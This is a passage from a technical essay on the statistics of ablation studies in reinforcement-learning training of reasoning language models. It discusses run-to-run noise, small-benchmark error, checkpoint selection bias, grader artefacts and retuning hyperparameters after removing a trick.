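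The VEP-RL ablation has only one run for each removal, so its drops are less certain. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the score falls below the three-seed control by 1.45 points without the weighting of whole answers, 1.05 without the weighting of individual tokens, and 0.53 without the contrast between right and wrong answers. If the standard deviation were known to be 0.34, the first two drops would pass an uncorrected 5 percent test, which requires 0.77 points. But the 0.34 is estimated from only three runs, and allowing for this raises the threshold to 1.69 points, which none of the three drops reaches. The weightings may well help, and scores also dropped in a second ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model, but the 9B ablation alone is weak evidence for them.

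A standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise enough to change conclusions like these. Even if the noise is normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. An observed standard deviation of 0.34 is therefore compatible with a true value from 0.18 to 2.1.

Testing a language model on many benchmarks doesn't make up for having only one training run. Each Atari game needs its own training run, so an ablation over 57 games contains 57 separate draws of training noise, much of which averages out. But a language model is trained once and then tested on every benchmark, so a lucky run may raise its scores on all of them.

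### Which recipes get repeated

Single runs at scale are easiest to justify when the drops are large. The full VAPO recipe peaked between 60 and 61 in three repeats, and the smallest drop in the table is 5 points. If the removals were as stable as the full recipe, single runs would be enough to show that all seven tricks helped. In Raoof and colleagues' comparison of data sources, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best source's lead of 4.3 points over the second is unlikely to be luck. But the bottom six sources span only 2.1 points, and six identical recipes would typically span about 2.5, so the ranking of those six could be pure noise.

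However, researchers mostly repeat recipes that already work. The usual candidates are the proposed method and perhaps its main baseline, after the team has tuned both and discarded versions that failed. Many tricks exist to prevent instability, so removing one can produce a recipe that is much noisier than the control. When the arms differ, the formula for the number of runs becomes

n ≈ 7.85 (s₀² + s₁²)/d²,

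where s₀ is the standard deviation of the full recipe and s₁ that of the removal. With s₀ = 0.5 and s₁ = 3, a 2-point drop needs about 18 runs per arm. Assuming that both arms vary by 0.5 would suggest a single run.

The OpenThoughts-Agent repeats show how choosing checkpoints can hide instability even within one recipe. The reward in the best run peaked at about 0.51 and later collapsed to about 0.14, and Raoof and colleagues used a checkpoint from before the collapse. The spread they measured across three runs therefore applies to checkpoints from the stable part of training. It would have been far larger if they had used a fixed stopping point that fell after a collapse in one run and before it in another. The runs also differed slightly in when they stopped and in the learning rate, which by itself would tend to exaggerate the noise.

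Occasional collapses also break the assumption in all these formulas that scores vary around one typical value. Suppose a recipe scores about 60 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the tenth. Its standard deviation is 12 points, but three repeats have a 73 percent chance of including no collapse, which would make the recipe look very stable. Three runs without a collapse can't rule out a collapse rate of 60 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. If all eight recipes in a table collapse one time in ten, whatever tricks they contain, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of eight single runs collapses. If that run is a removal, the table will show a drop of about 40 points that looks like the effect of removing the trick.

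Repeating the removal is the protection against this mistake that takes the least compute. For VAPO, a second run without value pretraining would have tested whether the removal regularly causes collapse or the first run was bad luck. Earlier work on PPO's collapse makes a regular effect likely, but most removals have no such independent support. If a team repeats a removal because its first score looked surprising, it should report the new runs separately, since averaging in the first score would bring back the selection bias that the repeat was meant to avoid.

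## Separating a real drop from test noise

A test score is an estimate of what a model can do. Testing the same model on AIME twice gives two different scores, because the model samples new answers each time. Testing it on another 30 problems, equally hard on average, would also change the score, because every model does better on some problems than on others. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the error from sampling answers prediction noise and the error from the choice of problems data noise. Sampling more answers per problem reduces only prediction noise. Variation between training runs is a third source of error.

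### Thirty problems, 960 answers

Suppose a test has n problems and each of two models answers every problem k times. Let p be a model's chance of solving a particular problem, and let v be the average of p(1 − p) over problems and models. Let σ be the standard deviation, across problems, of the difference between the two models' chances. The variance of the measured drop is then

σ²/n + 2v/(nk).

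The first term depends only on σ and the number of problems. Repeating the training runs doesn't remove it, since every run is scored on the same test. The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as k grows.

For avg@32 on AIME, n is 30 and k is 32. The largest possible v is 0.25, which occurs only if the model solves every problem half the time. One model's sampling error is therefore at most √(0.25/960), or 1.6 points, and the error of a difference is at most 2.3 points. Real models solve some problems almost always and others almost never, which makes v smaller. Wang found that a U-shaped distribution of success rates fits the data well. For models that average 50 percent, this distribution gives v = 0.125, which lowers the two errors to 1.1 and 1.6 points.

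The error from the choice of problems can be much larger. If σ is 0.25, it is 0.25/√30, or 4.6 points, however many answers the models sample. Adding the typical sampling error brings the total standard error to 4.8 points, so a drop would have to exceed about 9.5 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. The three smallest drops in the VAPO table (5, 6 and 7 points) could therefore come from the choice of problems, but the other four, of 14 points or more, are probably too large to be explained that way.

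Someone who cares only about the 30 problems in AIME 2024 can ignore σ and treat a 5-point drop as about three standard errors, but few people train a model just to solve those problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a trick that happens to help with two of them can look valuable yet do little on the next contest.

The same 960 answers give a more precise estimate if they cover more problems. This table assumes σ = 0.25 and v = 0.125.

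| Problems | Answers per problem | Standard error of a drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 120 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 480 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 960 | 1 | 1.8 |

Even with unlimited samples per problem, a test needs about 196 problems to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point drop, and about 4,900 to have the same chance of detecting a 1-point drop. On ScaleRL's 1,000 held-out problems, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

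### Comparing recipes problem by problem

These numbers depend heavily on σ. Wang compared many pairs of models on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 and found that data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise from one answer per problem. For models that solve about half the problems, this puts σ below 0.25. Two training runs that started from the same checkpoint were much more alike when tested on software repairs. Their data noise was about a sixth of their prediction noise, which would correspond to a σ of about 0.08 and an error of 1.5 points on 30 problems.

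The arms of an ablation also share a starting model and most of a recipe, so their σ may be closer to 0.08 than to 0.25. But they train separately for thousands of steps, and some tricks change which problems a model can solve within the length limit, both of which could raise σ.

Experimenters can calculate the standard error of a drop by subtracting one model's success rate from the other's on each problem, taking the standard deviation of these differences, and dividing by √n, where n is the number of problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison. Pairing doesn't change the measured drop, but it gives a smaller error because a hard problem lowers both models' scores, and subtracting removes most of that shared effect. Under the assumptions above, treating the two AIME scores as independent gives an error of about 9.3 points, while pairing gives 4.8. *Statistical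 Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to several models tested on the same problems, as in a leave-one-out table.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) pooled three years of AIME into 90 problems and found a gain of 4.1 points over a rival training method, with a paired 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.9. That implies a σ of about 0.13, although both models scored below 13 percent, which left little room for their results to differ. With only 30 problems, the interval around the same gain would have included zero.

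Counting the problems on which each model does better is a useful check on a difference in averages. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a procedure called RL-REPLACE with a base model on 60 AIME problems. RL-REPLACE had a higher success rate on 26 problems and a lower one on 4, a split that chance would almost never produce. Compared with the model trained with reinforcement learning, RL-REPLACE did better on 11 problems and worse on 13, which is no evidence of a difference.

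A common mistake is to treat 960 answers as 960 separate problems. For a model that averages 50 percent, this gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while resampling whole problems gives about 6.6. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these comparisons, the correct error can be more than three times the naive one. Even a correct standard error can mislead on a small test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually too narrow with fewer than a few hundred problems, and recommended Bayesian and other alternatives. Choices such as the prompt add more uncertainty. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, which would make the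 true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### A Sober Look

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. They tested nine models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, which has 40 problems from an easier contest. They varied the random seed, the temperature (how random the sampling is), top-p (how many unlikely tokens the sampling excludes), the hardware and the software.

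| What changed | Largest reported swing (points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs | 15 on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computing cluster, five compared | 8 on AIME |
| Evaluation software, two compared | 4.5 on AIME |

Hochlehnert and colleagues say the standard deviation across seeds is 5 to 15 points. But on a 30-problem test with independent answers, it can't exceed 9.1 points, and the largest in their main AIME 2024 results is 8.9. The 15-point figure is more likely a gap between high and low runs.

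Some of the hardware effect may be sampling noise too. If each cluster's score is an average over ten seeds, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 4.5 points across five clusters. The observed ranges were 8 points for one model and 6 for another. The software comparison covered two models with three seeds each, which is too little data to establish an effect. One model scored 26.6 in both programs, and the other scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other.

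Hardware can still change the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size and the number and type of GPUs affect a model's output even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. The cause is the same rounding differences that make training runs with the same seed diverge. Temperature zero therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable score. It also tests a different way of using the model, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. Researchers should test every row of an ablation on the same machines with the same software.

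Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under a common protocol, with ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. They chose the best sampling settings for each model. The table shows some of the score changes, in points, after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | After reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
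| R1-Distill-1.5B | STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, which disappeared in the retest. Among the models built on R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. Models that started from Qwen's base versions improved more consistently.

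One of their arguments is too strict. They point out that the gains on AIME 2024 fall within the range of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. STILL-3's gain of 6 points is about 2.6 standard errors if sampling is the only source of error. If we also count the variation from the choice of problems, it is only about 1.2 standard errors, assuming σ is 0.25. Their doubts about STILL-3 are therefore reasonable, but mainly because AIME has so few problems.

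They also interpret the smaller gains on AIME 2025 as overfitting to the older test. LIMR gained 10 points on the older test and lost about 1 on AIME 2025, but the difference between those changes has a standard error of about 7 points under the same assumption. Overfitting is more plausible because several models show the same pattern, but their results are not independent evidence because they were all tested on the same two exams.

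### The best checkpoint of each run

Researchers often test a model repeatedly during training and report its highest score. If the model's ability stays flat over 20 checkpoints, the highest score will be about 1.9 sampling errors too high on average. On AIME, that is about 2 points for avg@32 and about 12 points with one answer per problem.

The bias from picking each run's best checkpoint cancels out of the measured drop if both runs have equally noisy scores and the same number of checkpoints. Some bias remains if removing a trick makes training more erratic, or if one run lasts longer and has more chances at a lucky score.

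*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of where to branch partly written answers during training, measured how much scores rise when they are taken from the best checkpoint instead of at a fixed training budget. The average increase was 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the proposed methods. The main mathematics results held, but several methods with similar scores changed order. On one model, a proposed method led another by 23.3 to 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but the two tied at 21.2 under the fixed budget. An ablation that relies on 1-point drops would be vulnerable to the same problem.

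Choosing a checkpoint on a small test tends to inflate its score more. In *What Broke & Why*, a checkpoint chosen on about 36 questions had two scores, 66.7 and 41.7 percent, which fell to 55.6 and 35.0 percent on a 500-sample test. It still ranked first, so it was a good choice, but the small test had overstated its performance.

The simplest remedy is to choose the final step before training and report every arm's score at that step. Averaging several checkpoints around it reduces the noise further. In Wang's comparison of two software-repair runs, averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

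Comparing recipes at a fixed training step penalizes those that peak early. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many implementations return the final policy, although nothing guarantees that it is the best one. An experimenter who wants the best usable model can choose checkpoints by their scores on separate validation problems. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) did this for a recipe that trains models to work in a computer terminal. It applied the same rule to the baselines and kept the two test benchmarks for the final scores. Noise in the validation scores may still lead to a mediocre checkpoint, but it won't inflate the test score.

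### Larger tests and several benchmarks

A larger test is useful only if the models have room to differ on it. In *STEPS* (2026), one model's 95 percent interval runs from 62.7 to 89.4 on AIME 2024 and from 96.0 to 98.5 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 interval is far narrower, but the model already scores 97.3 on that test, so a trick could add at most 2.7 points.

Averaging benchmarks reduces noise less than one would expect from the total number of problems. The same model's average over five benchmarks has an interval from 74.7 to 82.8. Each benchmark counts equally, so the two AIME tests, with 60 problems between them, account for almost 90 percent of the variance from the choice of problems. Weighting benchmarks by size would reduce this error, but the average would then mostly measure performance on the easier problems.

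*DataFlex-RL* (2026) used 12 benchmarks to compare eight ways of selecting or weighting training questions. Plain GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B by 7.76 points. The eight methods' averages spanned only 0.97 points, and the paired interval for each method's difference from plain GRPO included zero. The choice of benchmarks could also change which method appeared best, so experimenters need to choose them before seeing the results.

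*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) combined several of these remedies to compare GRPO with supervised training on a model's own correct answers. The study tested the last step of every run on 300 problems, with three training seeds per arm, and reported paired intervals. With one set of training questions, GRPO led by 10.9 points (interval 6.7 to 15.1). Retesting the same trained model on another machine could move its score by up to 2.3 points, so Chaudhry drew no firm conclusion from a separate 2.7-point loss.

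The length limit also complicated the comparison, because GRPO produced longer answers and the test scored unfinished ones as wrong. Chaudhry recalculated the main results with every cut-off GRPO answer counted as wrong and every cut-off answer from the other method counted as right. GRPO still led by at least 6 points. The same check would suit an ablation of an overlong penalty or any other trick that changes answer length.

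### Weak baselines and misread answers

The score before reinforcement learning can be wrong too. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers and found that most reported lower starting scores than official releases or standardized tests did. One of them, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The reported starting score was about 49 percent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3 percent. With their figure as the starting score, the gain would be only about 6 points.

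However, that subtraction mixes two test setups. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version objected that a better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. The essay's authors agreed that retesting every model would be ideal, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released the trained models. The essay therefore shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but does not establish how large the true gains are.

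Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, could test this directly because the models were public. Grading programs often look for answers inside a particular box command. A base model may write "the answer is B" and get no credit, while its trained successor puts the same answer in the box. Using graders copied from public code, Lyu measured an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The gain was 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a grader that accepted either form. Pooled over the comparisons, 82 percent of the apparent gain came from answer format.

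The effect nearly vanished on free-form mathematics problems, because both the base and trained models already boxed almost all their answers. It was also almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter pair of models that used a different recipe.

These errors mostly inflate the total gain credited to reinforcement learning. They should affect a drop between two trained models less, because both models have usually learned the expected format. The exception is a removal that makes training fail early or changes how the model ends its answers. An experimenter who saves the full outputs can regrade every row with a second program without any new training.

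## Retuning after a removal

Even a drop in performance measured without noise can overstate the value of the removed trick, because researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters while the trick was in place. Hessel and colleagues, for example, tuned Rainbow by hand with all its components included. Retuning, which means searching again for good hyperparameters after removing the trick, usually makes the drop smaller.

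### Fixed and retuned drops

Write f(T, h) for the expected score of a recipe with tricks T and hyperparameters h, and let h\* be the best hyperparameters for the full recipe. The fixed drop keeps h\* after the removal, while the retuned drop gives each recipe its own best settings:

fixed drop = f(all, h\*) − f(all except i, h\*)

retuned drop = f(all, h\*) − max f(all except i, h), over all h.

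The search behind the second formula could always choose h\* again, so

max f(all except i, h) ≥ f(all except i, h\*), and therefore retuned drop ≤ fixed drop.

The performance drop before retuning and the drop after it differ by the amount the reduced recipe gains from its own tuning. In this invented example, trick A limits the size of each update, so the full recipe tolerates a higher learning rate than the reduced one.

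| Learning rate | Full recipe | Without A | Drop at this learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 52 | 40 | 12 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 47 | 22 | 25 |

The full recipe scores highest, at 52, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Removing A at that learning rate lowers the score by 12 points, to 40. Without A, the best learning rate is 1 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a score of 48, so the drop after retuning is only 4 points.

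The higher learning rate can be treated as a second trick that interacts with A. From a baseline of 48 with neither, A alone adds 2 points, the higher learning rate alone subtracts 8, and both together add 4. The combined effect is 10 points higher than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is +10. The 12-point drop from removing A without retuning is A's separate effect of 2 plus this interaction.

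### When the inequality fails

The inequality assumes that h\* really is the best setting for the full recipe. If the experimenter uses some other setting, each recipe falls short of its own best score by some amount, and

fixed drop = retuned drop + shortfall of the reduced recipe − shortfall of the full recipe.

The fixed drop is too small whenever the full recipe has the larger shortfall. This can easily happen when researchers add a trick to an old baseline and keep the baseline's settings. In the example, a team that stayed at 1 × 10⁻⁶ would measure a 2-point drop, half the retuned drop.

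Retuning only the reduced recipe can be just as misleading. Suppose the full recipe scores 47 at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. A sceptic who removes A and finds the better learning rate gets 48 and concludes that A does harm. Tuning both recipes would show that A adds 4 points.

The full recipe can also fall short of its best result because it was tuned for a different target from the one the ablation measures. Settings that maximize the training reward may not maximize the AIME score, and settings chosen in short runs may be poor for long ones, as happened with batch size in the ScaleRL experiments.

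Noise in the search can make the retuned drop too large or too small. Suppose h\* is the best setting with or without the trick, so the true fixed and retuned drops are equal. A noisy search will sometimes choose a worse setting for the reduced recipe, and fresh runs at that setting will then give a retuned drop larger than the fixed one. But if the experimenter skips the fresh runs and reports the winning score from the search, that score will be inflated because the search selects partly for luck, and the trick will look less useful than it is.

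### Which drop to use

The fixed drop predicts the effect of switching the trick off and changing nothing else. A team needs this number if a software update breaks the trick halfway through a project and there is no time for another search. In the example, the team would lose 12 points.

The retuned drop shows whether the recipe needs the trick at all. Someone designing a simpler recipe would choose a new learning rate anyway, so for them A is worth 4 points. The same figure is the relevant one for judging a paper's claim that its trick achieves something a well-tuned older method can't.

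This distinction has changed published rankings. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from 2019, when the developers of SiMPLe, an Atari agent, reported that it beat Rainbow after only 100,000 actions of training. Another group then retuned Rainbow for such short training, without changing the algorithm, and overtook SiMPLe. The retuned version, Data Efficient Rainbow (DER), updates its network after every action instead of every fourth, and counts ten steps of actual reward instead of three.

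*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of the same mistake on LunarLander. A simple new agent seemed far better than DQN, but DQN was still using default settings from another task, and it performed much better after retuning.

### How far good settings move

Retuning matters most when removing a component changes the best settings a lot and small departures from those settings lower scores sharply. Deep reinforcement learning studies have measured both effects, though none was designed to study leave-one-out tables.

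In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much scores depend on hyperparameter settings. They varied 11 hyperparameters of PPO, 8 of DQN and 7 of SAC on small control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots, with five seeds for each setting. The worst value they tried came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation on each task, but which ones differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot and the clipping range on Pendulum.

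The figure of 7 out of 126 overstates how sensitive scores are to settings in an ablation, since the worst value in a wide range can be far from anything a sensible person would use. A removal might move the best learning rate by only a factor of two. Eimer and colleagues also found that scores mostly changed smoothly with the settings, so a small shift would often lower the score only slightly.

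Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined whether the best hyperparameter values change between situations. They varied 12 hyperparameters of DER and of DrQ(ε), a version of DQN for short training, on 26 Atari games with five seeds, for a total of about 108,000 runs. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the tested values and scored how much the ranking changed between situations, from 0 (no change) to a maximum of 1. Values with overlapping results shared a rank.

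Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with every score below 0.5, but mostly did not carry over from 100,000 actions to a longer run of 40 million frames. Even Adam's epsilon, a small constant meant to prevent numerical errors, needed retuning for the longer runs. Settings carried over least well between games, and for some pairs of games the ranking of batch sizes was almost reversed.

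The comparison between agents is the closest to an ablation, because the two share the same basic algorithm but differ in several components. It suggests that removing one trick usually shifts the best settings less than changing the task or the training length does. But the score measures changes in rank, not lost points, so a low score doesn't guarantee a small gap between the fixed and retuned drops. The longer runs also suggest that borrowing settings for an ablation is risky. If an experimenter shortens every run to save compute, the full recipe may no longer be well tuned, in which case the inequality doesn't apply.

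### Tricks that change how hard tuning is

Some tricks are worth having because they make good settings easier to find. Even if performance doesn't drop when a trick is removed and the rest of the recipe is retuned, the trick could still save a team ten training runs on every new model. Khatri and colleagues prefer CISPO partly because its cap needed less tuning than DAPO's clipping limit.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure this. They first scale the scores so that tasks are comparable, then compute

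sensitivity = average over tasks of the best score on each task − best average score from one setting used on every task.

An algorithm has low hyperparameter sensitivity if one setting does nearly as well across all tasks as tuning for each task separately. Sensitivity measures the performance lost by not retuning when the task changes, much as the gap between fixed and retuned drops measures the performance lost by not retuning when a trick is removed.

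One study measured the tuned score and hyperparameter sensitivity of PPO and six variants that normalize the advantages, the value targets or the observations. For each algorithm, it tried five values of each of four hyperparameters, or 625 settings. It ran each setting 200 times on each of five simulated robots, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs of 3 million steps each. None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity, although researchers often recommend normalization because it is supposed to make tuning easier. All three kinds of advantage normalization raised the score but also raised the sensitivity.

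Two of the three variants, which divide advantages by a range of recent returns, raised sensitivity more than they raised the tuned score. They therefore lowered the best single setting's average, which equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity. Removing either one lowers the score for someone who tunes on every robot but raises it for someone who uses one setting for all five. The third variant, which subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation, improved both scores.

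The learning rates on the grid were a factor of ten apart, so a finer search might have changed the scores. Adkins and colleagues also left out settings at which more than a tenth of runs diverged, and averaged only the runs that survived. A trick that prevents divergence would get little credit under those rules, although preventing divergence is one of the main ways a trick can make tuning easier.

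A simpler measure is the share of settings that come close to the best one. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) used it in *Beyond Success Rates* to compare four methods that learn to reach a goal from recorded data. They tried 64 combinations of learning rate and one other hyperparameter, with five seeds each. On a maze task, the methods' best success rates were fairly similar, from 70 to 84 percent. But for two of the methods, 66 and 59 percent of the settings came within a tenth of the best, compared with 3 percent for each of the other two. Someone who tried three random settings would probably find one that close to the best with either of the first two methods, but not with the others.

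The share of settings that come close to a method's best result means little unless that best result is also reported. On another task, a quarter of one method's settings came within a fifth of its best result, but that best was a success rate of only 19 percent. In an ablation, an experimenter who sweeps the same settings for the full and reduced recipes can calculate the share for both without extra runs.

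### Evidence from language models

Language-model studies usually search far fewer settings, but they also show that good values depend on the rest of the recipe. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Lian varied one setting at a time, including the weight of the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. GRPO did best with weights of 0.0075 and 0.01. A weight of 0.04, which *DeepSeekMath* used for a 7-billion-parameter model, significantly reduced accuracy.

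The effect of the number of answers per question depended on the KL penalty. Small groups give noisy advantages, which make training less stable, and Lian found that a stronger penalty can offset some of this instability. DAPO, which normally has no KL penalty, did badly with two answers per question. An ablation that cut the group from eight answers to two and left the penalty at zero would therefore probably overstate how much the recipe needs large groups.

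Lian's ranking of the three algorithms is less convincing. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the untrained model scored 48.4 percent, PPO 50.3, GRPO 50.8, and DAPO without dynamic sampling 53.3. But Lian varied the learning rate only for PPO and reported no repeated runs, so DAPO's 2.5-point lead over GRPO could come from better-suited settings or from luck.

The best group size also differs between models. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with 4 or 16 answers per question and two seeds. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 40.3 percent with 4 answers and 30.8 with 16. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 16, scoring 36.5 against 34.8. Using the smaller model's best group size would have lowered the larger model's score by more than 9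 points, as much as many of the drops in published ablations.

### What LLMZERO searched

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain from tuning. In its system, also called LLMZERO, a language model reads the training curves, diagnoses problems and proposes new settings. The system can resume training from any saved checkpoint, so it builds a tree of partial runs, and the best path becomes a training schedule with several stages. At each stage, the system can change the learning rate, the KL penalty, the sampling temperature, the clipping range, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the length limit.

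In one experiment, default GRPO raised a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 30.5 to 44.0 percent on SSMR-Bench, a multiple-choice test of music theory. After 16 rounds of search, the best schedule scored 61.5 percent. The system chose that schedule on 200 validation questions and then scored it on 200 others. The 17.5-point difference is about 3.6 standard errors on a test of that size, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

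The 17.5-point gain shows how much a search can improve on a default GRPO setup. It doesn't measure how retuning changes the drop from removing a trick, because the search did not remove tricks one at a time. The gain is larger than five of the seven drops in the VAPO table, though the models and tests are too different for a direct comparison. A paper that beat the 44.0 with a new trick would need to show that a search over the old recipe's settings couldn't have done the same.

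Not all of the gain comes from better values for ordinary settings. On the same kind of test, Fang and colleagues also compared several methods on a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recipe tuned by hand on other tasks | 65.8 |
| Random search, 8 trials | 74.4 |
| LLMZERO restricted to one stage | 72.8 |
| LLMZERO | 82.2 |

Random search achieved about half of the full system's gain over the hand-tuned recipe. Longer training may explain part of that half, because each random trial made three or five passes through the data while the hand-tuned recipe made one. The rest of the full system's gain depended on changing settings during training, which a normal sweep doesn't do.

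A search can also do worse than the default. When a weaker language model proposed the settings in the 0.6-billion-parameter experiment, 16 rounds of search produced a score of 39.5, below the default's 44.0. On a biomedical test, random search with the larger model scored 37.6, while the hand-tuned recipe scored 39.0. The inequality assumes a perfect search, and neither of these was close to perfect. An experimenter who retunes after a removal should therefore include the original settings among the candidates.

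Settings from another task are at best a starting point for retuning. The schedule that LLMZERO found for music theory did almost as well as a fresh search on a general science test (58.3 against 58.5), but it scored 36.2 on the biomedical test, below the hand-tuned recipe.

### A workable procedure

Retuning every row of a table would take many more runs. A table with seven removals has eight recipes, including the full one. Trying six settings per recipe and then doing three fresh runs of each winner takes 72 runs, while running each recipe three times without retuning takes 24.

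If the full recipe is well tuned, the retuned drop is no larger than the fixed drop, so the experimenter can skip the sweep for any row where the fixed drop is small, saving nine runs per row. The confidence interval for the fixed drop still has to exclude a loss that matters. Rows with large drops need retuning, because a large drop could mean either that the trick is essential or merely that the old settings are wrong without it.

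For each remaining row, two or three settings are usually enough, and the mechanism of the trick suggests which ones:

| Trick removed | Settings to sweep |
|---|---|
| Clip higher | Learning rate, number of updates per batch |
| Advantage normalization | Learning rate, weight of any KL penalty or entropy bonus |
| Large groups of answers | KL penalty, learning rate, number of questions per batch |
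| Length-adaptive λ | The fixed λ that replaces it, learning rate |

These choices are educated guesses. Eimer and colleagues found that the most important setting varies by task, and recommended tuning as many as possible. If performance is still much lower after a small sweep, a random search over more settings is a sensible second attempt. A wider search may not need many runs. DEHB, an automated search method, tries many settings briefly and continues only the promising ones. On three video games, it used 16 full runs to find settings that ranked slightly above published ones, which had taken 810 runs to find.

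Shortened runs work well for rejecting a learning rate that makes training unstable. They are riskier for settings like batch size, where the value that performs best in a full run may improve slowly at first.

The full recipe and every ablation that the experimenter retunes need the same number of tuning trials. Otherwise, as Patterson and colleagues point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm with more hyperparameters can win just because it gets more attempts. If the removed trick has a setting of its own, the experimenter can use the trials that would have tuned it to test more closely spaced learning rates for the reduced recipe. The totals can rarely be made equal, because the team has usually spent months adjusting the full recipe without counting the runs. Patterson and colleagues advise erring in favour of the baseline, which here is the recipe without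 the trick. If the best value lies at the edge of the range tested, the range was probably too narrow.

The final scores must then come from seeds that were not used in the search. Eimer and colleagues showed how much this can matter by tuning PPO on Acrobot with a budget of ten full runs. The scores below are roughly the number of steps an agent needs to finish the task, so lower is better.

| Seeds used for tuning | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, fresh seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, fresh seeds |
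|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |

DEHB looked better than random search on the tuning seeds but was far worse on fresh ones. Using three tuning seeds instead of one helped random search, but DEHB still did poorly. Language-model runs seem to vary less from seed to seed, so the problem is probably milder there. Even so, it would be unfair to compare a removal's tuning score with a control's score on fresh seeds.

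Fresh seeds give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, but the search may have missed a better setting. Patterson and colleagues suggest resampling the search runs many times and picking a winner each time, which shows how uncertain the choice is. The average of those winning scores is at least as high as the original winning score, so it keeps the upward bias and can't replace fresh runs.

A paper can describe its retuning in a few lines by listing the settings and ranges searched, the number of runs for each recipe, the score used to select settings, the seeds for each stage, and the values chosen for each row. Printing the drops with and without retuning side by side also helps. If a table reports no retuning, a reader can treat its drops as upper limits only with good evidence that the full recipe was well tuned for the same task and training length.

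## What replications of reasoning recipes found

A published drop in score from removing a trick is one team's measurement in one recipe. The best outside check is to rerun that recipe with and without the trick, using the same model, data and code, but such reruns are rare. More often, another team has tested the trick in its own recipe, and anyone comparing the two results has to list what else differed.

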